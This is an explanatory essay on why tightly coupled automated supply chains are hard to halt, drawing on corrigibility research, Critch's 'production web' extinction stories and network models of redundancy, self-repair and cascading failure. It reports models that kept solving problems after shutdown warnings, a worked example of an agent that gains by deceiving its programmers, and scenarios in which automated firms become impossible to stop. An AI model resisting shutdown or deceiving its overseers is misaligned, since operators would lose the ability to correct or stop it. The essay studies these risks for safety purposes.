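# Halting tightly coupled automated supply chains when their operators want them stopped

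## What it means to stop an interlocking automated system

An automated supply chain is a set of linked computer systems and machines that predict demand for a product, buy the inputs, make the product, deliver it and pay for it, while people supervise and step in when something goes wrong. Parts of such chains are common, such as software that reorders stock, robots that pick goods and algorithms that schedule factories. Chains that run end to end without human decisions are still rare. Each part of a chain has at least one operator, meaning a person or organisation with the authority to run or stop it. A deliberate halt occurs when operators choose to stop a chain or part of what it does.

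When machines and programs depend on one another, switching off one part may leave the rest running, or may shut down things nobody meant to stop. Both can happen even when the equipment responds correctly to every command.

### The layers and who can stop them

Automation reached the supply chain piecemeal. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) sorted earlier research by how broad the automated decisions were. Some studies automated single tasks such as data entry or price negotiation, others coordinated production schedules and stock levels, and only a few dealt with choosing partners and forming a whole chain. AI agents, programs built on language models that can plan and act through other software, now link these tasks. *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025) combines forecasting, supplier search, negotiation and ordering in one system. In *Reliability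 and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), the best agents outperformed human teams that ran the same system. Well-configured agents cut total costs by up to 80%, but agents that were not well configured remained unreliable.

A typical chain has seven layers, each of which passes instructions or goods to the next.

| Layer | What it does | Who can stop it | What carries on afterwards |
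|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Predicts sales | The buyer's planners, or the company that hosts the software | Purchasing, on the last forecast |
| Purchasing software | Turns the forecast into orders | The buyer; a supplier can also refuse an order | Orders already sent |
| Production schedule | Assigns orders to production lines and hours | The supplier's planners | Batches already under way |
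| Machine controllers | Run ovens, pumps and coolers | Plant staff, or an automatic safety system | Deliveries of raw material |
| Warehouse robots | Store and pick goods | The warehouse company | Lorries already on the road |
| Carriers | Move the goods | The haulage company or the driver | Production, until storage fills up |
| Payment | Settles invoices | The buyer's finance staff, or the bank | Deliveries, until credit runs out |

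A hypothetical chilled-food supply chain shows how the authority to stop a system is divided. A wholesaler buys from a dairy, a kitchen that makes ready meals and a packer of cut vegetables. Every night the wholesaler's ordering agent forecasts demand and places orders with all three. A contractor runs the refrigerated warehouse, where robots store and pick the goods, and a haulage company delivers to supermarkets and to a hospital that keeps about one day's food in stock. Counting the bank and the company that hosts the agent, eight organisations can each stop some part of the chain. The wholesaler controls forecasting, purchasing and payment, which is more layers than anyone else controls, but it cannot stop the kitchen's ovens or the haulage company's lorries.

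### Corrigibility: the problem of one agent

AI safety researchers have mostly studied stopping as a question about a single agent and whether it will cooperate. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the property its standard definition. A corrigible agent accepts correction from the people who built it, and it has to meet at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
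2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

These conditions are hard to meet because an agent that maximises a score can usually score more by continuing to run. The narrower "shutdown problem" is to find a scoring rule under which the agent obeys a shutdown button and has no incentive to interfere with it. A small calculation in the spirit of the 2015 paper shows the difficulty. Suppose ordinary work earns an agent 100 points and shutting down on command earns it 50. If the agent behaves honestly, its programmers press the button half the time, and it can expect 75 points. If it deceives them, ordinary work earns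 it only 95 points, but they press the button only one time in ten, so its expected score rises to 90.5 and it chooses deception. If the reward for shutting down is raised far above 100, the agent instead gains by getting someone to press the button. In the simplest case, setting the reward equal to the most that ordinary work could earn removes both incentives, but Soares and colleagues knew of no general solution that met all their requirements.

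Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gave a set of values that meets them, including for an agent that makes copies of itself. It also proves that no general procedure can verify that an arbitrary agent is safe after an attacker has altered it.

Researchers disagree about how much present systems resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the most comprehensive experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply cut this to 0% and 2% in two of them but only to 72% in the third, and researchers at Google DeepMind removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad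 concludes that this is weak evidence that models would resist in situations where resistance would be catastrophic. That seems fair, but a supply chain could be hard to stop even if no model resisted.

### Many systems, many operators

The 2015 definition assumes one agent, one group of programmers and one button. This was reasonable because the definition addressed the danger that a machine more intelligent than its makers might disable the button, which depends mainly on the agent's incentives. Condition 4 extends to other systems, but only to those the agent itself creates. The ordering agent in the chilled-food chain did not create the kitchen's production schedule or the warehouse robots, so it could meet all four conditions while the kitchen kept cooking.

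Even within one company, stopping one agent may not stop the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent, but the sub-agents it assigned tasks to carry on with no one governing them. The paper proposes passing the interruption down from parent to child, but systems at different companies usually have no common parent to pass it down.

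Stopping a single program also involves several parts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects a language model to its tools, separately considers how a stop affects running tools, open requests for human approval, helper agents and later calls to the model. In its tests, no new tool started after the program accepted a stop, and the helpers stopped as well. But if the program was waiting to retry a failed step, it handled the stop as a failure. One stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found out why.

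The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different parties typically control them. If one tool is cut off, the program may retry or find another, and if its server is shut down, the program can start again elsewhere. Interrupting the agent at any of these places does not undo the messages, orders and payments that have already gone out, which are most of what matters in a supply chain.

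Stopping a system also requires deciding whose commands count. An agent usually answers to its developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its users, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that their interests may conflict. It distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people entitled to correct it, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. Perez cites a real case of a submissive agent that deleted its files and shut itself down for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. In a food supply chain, an impostor could easily cut off a hospital's deliveries in the same way.

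Formal work on stopping interlocking systems has only begun. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, model two agents, each of which can either act or let a human choose for it. They count the pair as corrigible when the only stable outcome is that both defer to the human. Whether this happens depends on how the agents' payoffs interact. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them defers more as the human becomes less rational. The model has only one human, so it does not cover disagreement between operators. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) concludes that limited tests of individual agents do not establish that anyone can correct the system they form.

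### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

How a stop spreads depends on how the parts are linked. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed two ways of describing these links in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, because the links have little slack in time or stock. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed component from the rest. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, gives a university as an example. Its parts interact in unexpected ways, but it has plenty of slack and can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both interactively complex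 and tightly coupled. Perrow held that in such systems small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, whatever precautions people take.

His chart puts most manufacturing among the loosely coupled systems with simple interactions, but some continuous processes, such as bread-making, among the tightly coupled ones. Automated chilled food production probably belongs closer to bread-making. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US health agency, ties tight coupling to processes that must finish within a certain time once they have begun, as milk processing must. Automation can also add complexity. If the ordering agent and the haulage company's route planner run on the same cloud service, they have a connection that appears on neither company's plans.

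Tight coupling leaves little time to correct a stop made in the wrong place, and complexity makes the right place harder to find. According to *Accidents, Normal*, tight coupling also calls for central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But complex interactions call for local decisions, because only the people on the spot can make sense of them. Perrow saw no clear way to meet both needs without a costly redesign.

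Engineers have objected that redesign is less hopeless than Perrow suggested. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding spare parts and safety devices, which does add complexity. Designers can also decouple the parts of a system. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to fix their mistakes. A supply chain could do something similar with larger stocks and manual checkpoints, but it would lose some of the efficiency that led companies to automate.

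### Four requirements

A deliberate halt should be *selective*, stopping only what the operators meant to stop. It should be *safe*, leaving everything it affects in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without causing harm. Cutting the power does not always achieve this. An escalator can usually stop at once, but an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled wind-down. The halt should also be *complete*, ending both the function and any work in progress that would carry it on. Finally, it should be *lasting*, so that the function stays off until someone with authority restarts it.

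The distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in appears in all four. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that the usual "just switch it off" reply assumes that people can spot the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They also point out that redundancy can help or hinder a shutdown, since an independent backup can keep essential services going, but extra copies of the targeted process make it harder to stop.

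An accidental stoppage differs from a deliberate halt in that it can start with the loss of any essential input, at any moment, and need not spare critical services such as hospitals. A burst pipe or a missing shipment of labels can stop a factory. Afterwards, almost everyone involved wants the factory running again, and the chain's defences (automatic restarts, alternative suppliers and emergency stock) help them restart it. In a deliberate halt, those defences work against the operators. A chain that breaks easily can therefore still be hard to halt in a controlled way. Breakdowns are useful evidence of how far a stop spreads and how long a restart takes, but they reveal much less about whether anyone could have stopped one function alone, or kept it stopped. The fragility of real supply chains therefore does not by itself refute the worry that a "production web" of automated companies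 could become impossible to stop.

### Stopping only the ordering agent

Suppose a laboratory finds traces of peanut in one of the kitchen's ready meals, and the label does not mention peanut. The wholesaler wants to remove that meal from the supply chain until the kitchen has fixed the fault, and to keep everything else running. At six in the evening a manager shuts down the ordering agent.

The halt fails to be selective because the agent also buys the milk and vegetables, and those orders stop too. By the second day, the hospital is running short of food that had nothing wrong with it.

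Lorries that loaded in the afternoon keep arriving at the warehouse, which another company runs. If the warehouse's software accepts only deliveries that match an open order, and shutting down the agent closed the order file, the robots leave the pallets on the loading dock, where the food warms up. The shutdown has then made the warehouse unsafe, although every robot is working correctly and the manager changed nothing there.

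The manager has stopped the buying of the peanut meal but not its delivery, which is the dangerous part. The kitchen received this week's order days ago, and its ovens are still following the schedule. The warehouse holds three days' stock, which robots keep picking for customers, and the hospital keeps serving the meal to patients.

The halt may not last either. Companies commonly run a monitoring program that starts a new copy of any important service that stops responding. If the manager disables that too, an older rule in the purchasing software may take over and reorder whatever falls below a minimum level. Whichever restarts first will order more than usual because stock is low, and that includes peanut meal. These failures need not all happen together. For example, a restart within a minute would save the milk orders but undo the halt.

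A better halt would begin at the warehouse, where the contractor can block the one product. The haulage company would call back the lorries that carry it, the kitchen would cancel the remaining batches, the wholesaler would delete the meal from the agent's catalogue, and someone would find the hospital a substitute. Deleting the meal from the catalogue is the only one of these steps that the wholesaler can take at six in the evening without ringing another organisation.

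## Arguments that a network of automated firms could become unstoppable

The wholesaler in the chilled-food example could get the peanut meal out of the chain by making enough phone calls. Some AI safety researchers fear that a whole economy of automated companies could reach a point where phone calls would no longer help. Andrew Critch (2021) made this argument through short stories in the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In most of the stories, a network of automated companies brings about human extinction, although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

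### The production web

In Critch's first story, competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction and utilities, start trading with one another and with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. One member develops software that can upgrade the management software, and within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

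In one scenario, oversight of the companies weakens although nobody abolishes it. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, nobody can stop the companies, and farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run out.

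Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves. In a fast version, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency make deals with almost every major company within 150 days of launch. Critch tells the story four times to show that the ending stays the same despite these changes. He calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it recovers from interference and that it does not matter who carries out which step.

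Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different moments, but the destination stays the same. Anyone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch thinks that shutting down one automated firm may likewise not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

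### Competitive pressure as a control loop

In Critch's account, competitive pressure acts as a control loop, correcting deviations as a thermostat does when a room cools. It rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including any that waits for people. If a regulator closes one automated steelmaker, its customers still need steel, so the price rises and rivals expand until the industry makes almost as much steel as before. Critch therefore proposes weakening the loop by reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" and designing more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what level is tolerable.

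The strength of this argument depends on how quickly rivals would replace a closed firm. A reader who reviewed the post objected that its stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. A government could stay ahead by closing firms one after another if replacing each one took years, but not if it took days. The stories don't give replacement times, and nobody has built a production web in which to measure them.

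### How shutdown fails in the stories

In Critch's stories, people might have stopped the companies at several points. Legal action fails because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. In the fast version, the companies build free houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments respond slowly because the companies, unlike a pandemic, appear to be doing good.

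The most direct attempt to shut down the web comes in the version where the banks automate. Some countries have loosened their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have followed or lost ground. People then ask their governments to shut the web down and return to human-run production. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive", so no shutdown occurs.

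By the end of the stories, the companies' facilities are also "well-defended", which implies that machines or firms would resist a shutdown. The civil-war version would largely hold without those defences, because people who expected to go hungry might defend the factories themselves. It is therefore the most relevant version for a supply chain in which every machine obeys. Its weakness is that it assumes the web must be stopped or left running as a whole. A government that could keep food and power going while it closed the rest would face a much easier choice.

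### Dependence and five other obstacles

Oliver Sourbut's *Can’t we just unplug it?* grew out of a meeting at the UK's Foreign Office, where officials asked him the question in the title. He sets aside whether an AI system would have a motive to avoid shutdown and looks at what makes any system hard to unplug. He describes six properties, and enough of any one of them can be sufficient:

- **Rapidity:** the system gains power faster than people can react.
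- **Imperceptibility:** people fail to notice its growing power or harmful aims until too late.
- **Robustness:** it has no single point of failure, so the act of unplugging it is difficult.
- **Dependence:** some or all people benefit from its continued operation, despite the harm it does.
- **Defence:** it may act against anyone who tries to unplug it, for example with weapons, propaganda or legal protection.
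- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or grows, which is a common way to acquire the other properties.

Developers have a clear incentive to make their systems robust and, while they compete for customers, much the same incentive to pursue rapidity and dependence. Sourbut thinks their incentives are more mixed for the remaining properties. Half of the listed properties could therefore develop through ordinary business, even if no machine misbehaves.

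Dependence differs from the other five because it makes the people who could shut a system down less willing to do so. Sourbut compares a system that people depend on to a bank that is "too big to fail", whose failure would do too much damage elsewhere for anyone to permit it. That damage makes a shutdown less attractive even to someone who weighs it impartially. Those who may lose a livelihood, a necessity or just a comfort also have a personal reason to oppose it. Talk of whether "we" can unplug something hides this disagreement. Countries struggle to agree on energy and climate, where the danger is relatively clear, and Sourbut expects agreement to be harder on AI, where the danger is ambiguous.

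In the chilled-food chain, the wholesaler may want the ordering agent off while the hospital, with one day's food in stock, needs it on, even though both understand the situation. To address such dependence, Sourbut suggests either avoiding reliance on capable but unproven systems or preparing in advance to relieve the harm a shutdown would cause. He sees no clear remedy for robustness. He expects the earliest difficulties with unplugging AI to come from dependence, perhaps as much from emotional attachment to AI companions as from economic need. In supply chains, economic dependence surely matters more.

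Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from companies to the main systems of society. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over these systems as present trends and incentives continue, without any single transformative advance in AI and without openly hostile machines. They mostly advise prevention, by anticipating the risk, moderating the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's influence. They expect this to take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social interventions. If they are right, reliance on AI gets harder to reverse the longer it continues, because people have less influence left to reverse it with.

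*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people are losing influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because automated firms need chips, electricity and public order, and a society that was losing control of its institutions might fail to supply them. The network might then stop by accident, without anyone deliberately halting it.

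### Firms that serve their owners

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their users intend, asked in the comments on Critch's post where the harm comes from. He argued that a firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with the other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. It would then use the proceeds for the shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. Christiano agreed that competition pushes firms to produce and reinvest, but said it does not determine how the wealth is eventually used. If a faithful automated chief executive saw disaster coming, it could warn the board. He concluded that the stories are dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their owners want.

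He also doubted that looking after people would put anyone at much of a disadvantage. If the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves 95%, he estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The drop may be smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the 95% saver's wealth would grow about 6,900-fold in that time, and their share of the world's wealth would fall by less than a third.

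Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slowed down, but they fail to agree to do so, partly because of antitrust law. Critch describes the result as a failure of bargaining between the boards.

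Christiano disagreed, because he considered a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants to be a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was over how much effort the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and the main problem was competition between the boards. Christiano's description would fit better if correcting the system took a large part of the effort that went into training it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that if each AI did serve its owner, the owners could ask their AIs to design the missing agreement.

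Christiano seems to be right that extinction in these stories requires badly misaligned systems, but the bargaining failure can arise without them, between boards that each have a working off switch and a good reason not to use it.

### Do corrigible parts make a corrigible whole?

Suppose three rival firms each have one owner and an AI system that obeys that owner perfectly. Running a firm earns its owner 6 points. Each running firm also does 3 points of damage to each owner, including its own, perhaps by using up a shared water supply. An owner who stops their firm earns nothing and still suffers the damage from the firms that keep running.

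| Other firms still running | Owner's result if the firm keeps running | Owner's result if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Two | −3 | −6 |
| One | 0 | −3 |
| None | 3 | 0 |

Each owner ends up at −3 if all three firms keep running and at 0 if all three stop, so everyone would gain from a joint halt. But an owner who stops alone falls to −6. Promises to stop do not solve this, because an owner who believed the other two were about to stop could keep running and get 3. So no owner gives the order to stop, and all three systems keep running even though each would obey it.

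Real automated firms would also be one another's suppliers and customers, which could help their owners halt them. Suppose a firm left running alone could sell nothing. It would earn no points and still do its 3 points of damage, so its owner's result in the bottom row would be −3 instead of 3. Once the others had stopped, that owner would want to stop too. A joint halt would then hold without enforcement, provided the owners trusted one another enough to begin. The trading links that make Critch's web hard to dismantle one firm at a time would make it easier to halt all at once.

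### What the single-agent results cover

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the strongest formal result on obedience, for an assistant that can wait for a human's approval before it acts. The assistant has five goals in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do its task well. The goals are weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a higher goal. If the assistant learns these goals imperfectly, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that grows with the size of the errors.

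The model has one human and one assistant, together with any agents that the assistant creates with the same goals. It does not cover rival firms with separate operators. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an assistant can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes vigilance, meaning that the human switches the assistant off whenever stopping would be better than letting it act. Every owner in the table is vigilant, since each compares −3 with −6 and correctly leaves the switch alone.

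The model measures gradual loss of control, and a corrigible assistant is not allowed to take an action expected to increase that loss more than doing nothing would. But if rival firms' actions cause the loss, every assistant could pass this test while its owner's control kept shrinking.

Thorstad also considers a single agent. He argues that a request to stop makes a difference in itself, because it warns the agent that carrying on may be disastrous. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. The argument is a fair reply to the fear that capable agents will generally resist shutdown, but it does not help the three firms, because nobody tells their systems to stop.

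Thorstad also shows that making an agent safe to shut down can reduce its performance. One training method teaches agents not to prefer a longer run to a shorter one. He considers a simple game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends play from two steps to five. Ordinary agents often learn to press the button and collect more coins. The specially trained agents choose at random between the short game and the long one, so they miss some of those coins, and this loss can grow without limit as the extra steps offer more. If only one firm adopted such a method, only that firm would risk losing performance. Its owner could then face the same kind of choice as in the table, this time about whether to install a more reliable off switch.

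### One authority over every firm

The result changes if one authority can order a halt and fine any owner who ignores it. With a fine of 4 points, an owner who keeps a firm running gets −7, −4 or −1, depending on how many others run, while an owner who stops still gets −6, −3 or 0. Stopping is now better in every case. Corrigibility then works as its advocates hope, because owners who decide to comply can rely on their systems to obey, so the network as a whole is corrigible too.

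Carl Shulman, another commenter on Critch's post, thought something like this would happen in practice. He argued that the United States, its allies and China account for a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry, and that they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them of the danger, there would be few enough of them to strike a bargain, and they would have the power to enforce it. Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10% or more that, at some point this century, two or more cultures would each keep loosening control over their technology until humanity died out. Both positions are personal judgements, and Shulman's depends on the warnings being honest and early.

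Whichever authority orders the halt, it has to be able to stop every firm. Suppose a fourth firm operates in a country that ignores the order. Before the halt, all four owners are at −6. If the fourth firm carries on as before, the three owners who stop rise to −3. If it takes over all their business, it does as much damage as four firms, and they fall to −12. This is an example of Critch's control loop, and it is why countries with looser rules matter so much in his story.

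The table also leaves out the firms' customers. If the three firms feed a city, an authority with full legal power to stop them still needs another source of food before it does so. Without one, it faces the same choice as the governments in Critch's story and may well decide as they did.

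## What mathematics says about redundancy, dependency and self-repair

Even if the authority has found another source of food and every owner is willing to stop, the halt can still go wrong. One supplier among many may miss the order, a monitoring program may restart what an operator has just switched off, or the stop may spread to a service that everyone wanted to keep. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have studied all these problems, usually to keep systems running, and much of what they found also applies to stopping them.

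### Twenty substitutes

Suppose *n* kitchens can make the same ready meal, and each obeys a stop order with probability *p*. If they respond independently, the probability that they all stop is *p*ⁿ. With twenty kitchens and *p* = 95%, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one kitchen keeps cooking nearly two times in three. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, each kitchen would have to obey 99.74% of the time.

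The same arithmetic is the reason for having substitutes. If each of the twenty kitchens independently has a 5% chance of being out of action on a given day, the chance that all are out together is about one in 10²⁶. Because the meal stops only when all twenty are out, a deliberate halt fails if even one keeps working.

If a shutdown misses one of twenty equal-sized kitchens and that kitchen cannot grow, output falls to 5% of its former level, which may be tolerable. If the remaining kitchen can take over the other nineteen's customers, output recovers, as it does in Critch's account of competitive pressure.

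The calculation's weakest assumption is that the kitchens respond independently. If all twenty run the same scheduling software, and that software either accepts the stop order everywhere or rejects it everywhere, the chance of a complete halt is 95% instead of 36%. Real suppliers probably fall between these two cases. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) describes research on power grids in which some groups of components tend to fail together. Where suppliers behave like that, *p*ⁿ underestimates the chance of a complete halt. However, when all twenty kitchens share the same software, a single fault could keep them all running.

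Repeating the order helps if kitchens miss it at random. If the authority sends a second order to those that missed the first, each kitchen's chance of having stopped rises to 99.75%, and the chance that all twenty have stopped rises to 95%. But if a kitchen is still running because it is in another country, or because the authority has an old address for it, a second order will fail for the same reason as the first.

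### Restarting faster than anyone can stop

Some systems restore whatever they lose. The software that runs most cloud services, for example, automatically restarts programs that crash. Suppose operators stop each running unit at an average rate *s*, and an automatic process restores each stopped unit at an average rate *r*. When a share *x* of the units is running, stops remove *s* × *x* of the total per minute and repairs return *r* × (1 − *x*). The share settles where these are equal, at

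*x* = *r* / (*r* + *s*).

If operators stop each unit once every five minutes of running time, *s* is 0.2 per minute. If a repair takes thirty seconds, *r* is 2 per minute, and the share of units running is 2 divided by 2.2, or about 91%. Each unit runs for five minutes out of every five and a half, which gives the same share. To get the share down to 10%, operators would have to stop each unit about every 3.3 seconds of running time.

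Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so slowing the repairs works as well as speeding up the stops. If each restart needed a person and took an hour, stopping units every five minutes would leave only about 8% of them running. The repair rate, *r*, is probably the most important difference between a partly automated chain and a fully automated one, which could have the same suppliers and links but would have a much higher *r*. If operators can turn the repair process off, *r* is zero and they need to stop each unit only once.

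The formula treats every unit as separate. Valdez and colleagues model a network whose units recover after a time but also fail whenever too few of their neighbours are active. Under the same conditions, the network can be mostly active or mostly inactive, depending on its history, and a network of limited size sometimes flips between the two states. Stopping most of the network at once might therefore work where stopping it piece by piece had failed, because each restored unit would soon fail again for lack of active neighbours. The three firms that could sell only to one another were in a similar position.

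### Repair by finding new partners

A network can also recover without restoring anything that operators removed. Gallos and Fefferman (2018), in *Simple and efficient self-healing strategy for damaged complex networks*, tested a rule that lets the surviving parts reconnect:

1. Each part keeps track of what share of its original neighbours still works.
2. If the share falls below a threshold, such as half, the part tries to add one new link.
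3. The new link goes to a randomly chosen survivor that was at most two steps away in the original network, such as a neighbour's neighbour.

No part has information on the state of the whole network, and nobody coordinates the repair. In the chilled-food chain, a kitchen that lost its vegetable packer would follow the rule by buying directly from one of the farms that had supplied the packer.

Gallos and Fefferman simulated the rule on a map of the links between 332 US airports. After they removed the 66 best-connected airports, the largest group that could still reach one another contained only 30 of the remaining 266, or 11%. Every airport that had lost more than half its neighbours then tried to add a link, and the largest group grew to 235 airports, or 88%. Adding the same number of links at random restored much less. The local rule works well because the fragments of a damaged network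 usually lie close together, often separated by a single missing part, and because it adds links where the damage is worst.

The airport result suggests that closing a large network's hubs, the obvious way to halt it with little effort, may not stop it for long if the smaller members can make new arrangements among themselves. Gallos and Fefferman also found that repair works better when it runs during an attack than when it starts afterwards, so closing hubs one at a time would be especially ineffective.

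However, their measure of success was generous, because it was based only on whether a route existed, not on how much traffic the route could carry. Two small airports with a new link between them cannot handle the passengers of a closed hub, and a farm that delivers whole carrots does not replace a factory that washes and cuts them. Closing the hubs could still cut output a great deal, even if the network stayed connected.

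### Two networks that need each other

When parts of a supply chain depend on one another, a halt can also stop more than operators intend. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that need each other to work. In their example, power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them.

In the model, each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the same station. Links within each network are random, with an average of *k* per member. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. Smaller fragments count as dead. A stop then spreads in rounds:

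1. Someone switches off a random share of the stations, and their computers lose power. Some of the remaining stations are now cut off from the main cluster of the grid, so they fail too.
2. The computers that relied on those stations lose power. The computer network has different links from the grid, so it breaks in different places, and some computers that still have power lose contact with their main cluster.
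3. The stations that those computers controlled fail, which breaks up the grid further. The failures pass back and forth until a round in which nothing new fails.

The following table shows how many of every 1,000 station-computer pairs are still working. The figures come from applying the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues to two very large networks with an average of four links per member.

| After round | 350 switched off at the start | 400 switched off at the start |
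|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 600 |
| 1 | 588 | 527 |
| 2 | 512 | 434 |
| 3 | 485 | 391 |
| 5 | 466 | 343 |
| 10 | 460 | 267 |
| 13 | 460 | 183 |
| 14 | 460 | 114 |
| 15 | 460 | 0 |

Switching off 50 more stations in every 1,000 reduces the number of surviving pairs from 460 to zero. If the grid did not depend on the computers, the failures would end after round 1, with 588 stations still working after the smaller shutdown and 527 after the larger one.

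A single random network loses its main cluster when the share of members left after the initial stop falls to 1/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per member. For two coupled networks, the threshold is about 2.4554/*k* (also given in the review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, 2010). With four links per member, these thresholds are 25% and 61%. An operator could therefore switch off nearly three-quarters of an isolated grid before its main cluster disappeared, but switching off 39% of a coupled grid would collapse both networks. The main cluster of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing, whereas in coupled networks about 31% of the paired members still work just above the threshold and none do just below it.

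An operator might not recognise the danger in time to act. Between rounds 5 and 10 in the right-hand column, the network loses only about 15 pairs per round, and someone watching could easily think the losses were levelling off. Near the threshold, each failure causes one more on average, so the cascade may die out or continue until the network collapses (Shnerb, 2025, *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*). Valdez and colleagues see an opportunity in this slow period, because a little help at the right moment could stop the cascade. They also warn that a network close to its threshold looks stable, although very little further damage would bring it down.

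In a single network, a few members with many links protect the rest against random failures. But wide variation in the number of links makes coupled networks easier to collapse, because a station with fifty links may depend on a computer with only one.

The remedy is to make fewer parts depend on the other network. Havlin and colleagues report simulations in which the collapse was abrupt when 80% of the parts were dependent and gradual when 10% were. Their example of an independent part is a server with an emergency power supply. In a food supply chain, an independent part might be a cold store with its own generator or a hospital with a week's food in stock. This result supports the engineers who responded to Perrow by proposing to decouple the parts of dangerous systems.

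Valdez and colleagues stress that such models show how a collapse could happen and do not predict what any particular system will do. The effect is real, since *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports an experiment that produced it in coupled layers of superconducting material. But the experiment gives no threshold for a supply chain, where firms hold stocks and can change suppliers. The model also switches stations off at random, whereas operators can choose which ones to switch off. Operators who know which station powers which computer can stop far more of the network without losing the part they want to keep. Without that knowledge, a deliberate halt is little better than a random one.

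### Why self-repair never finishes

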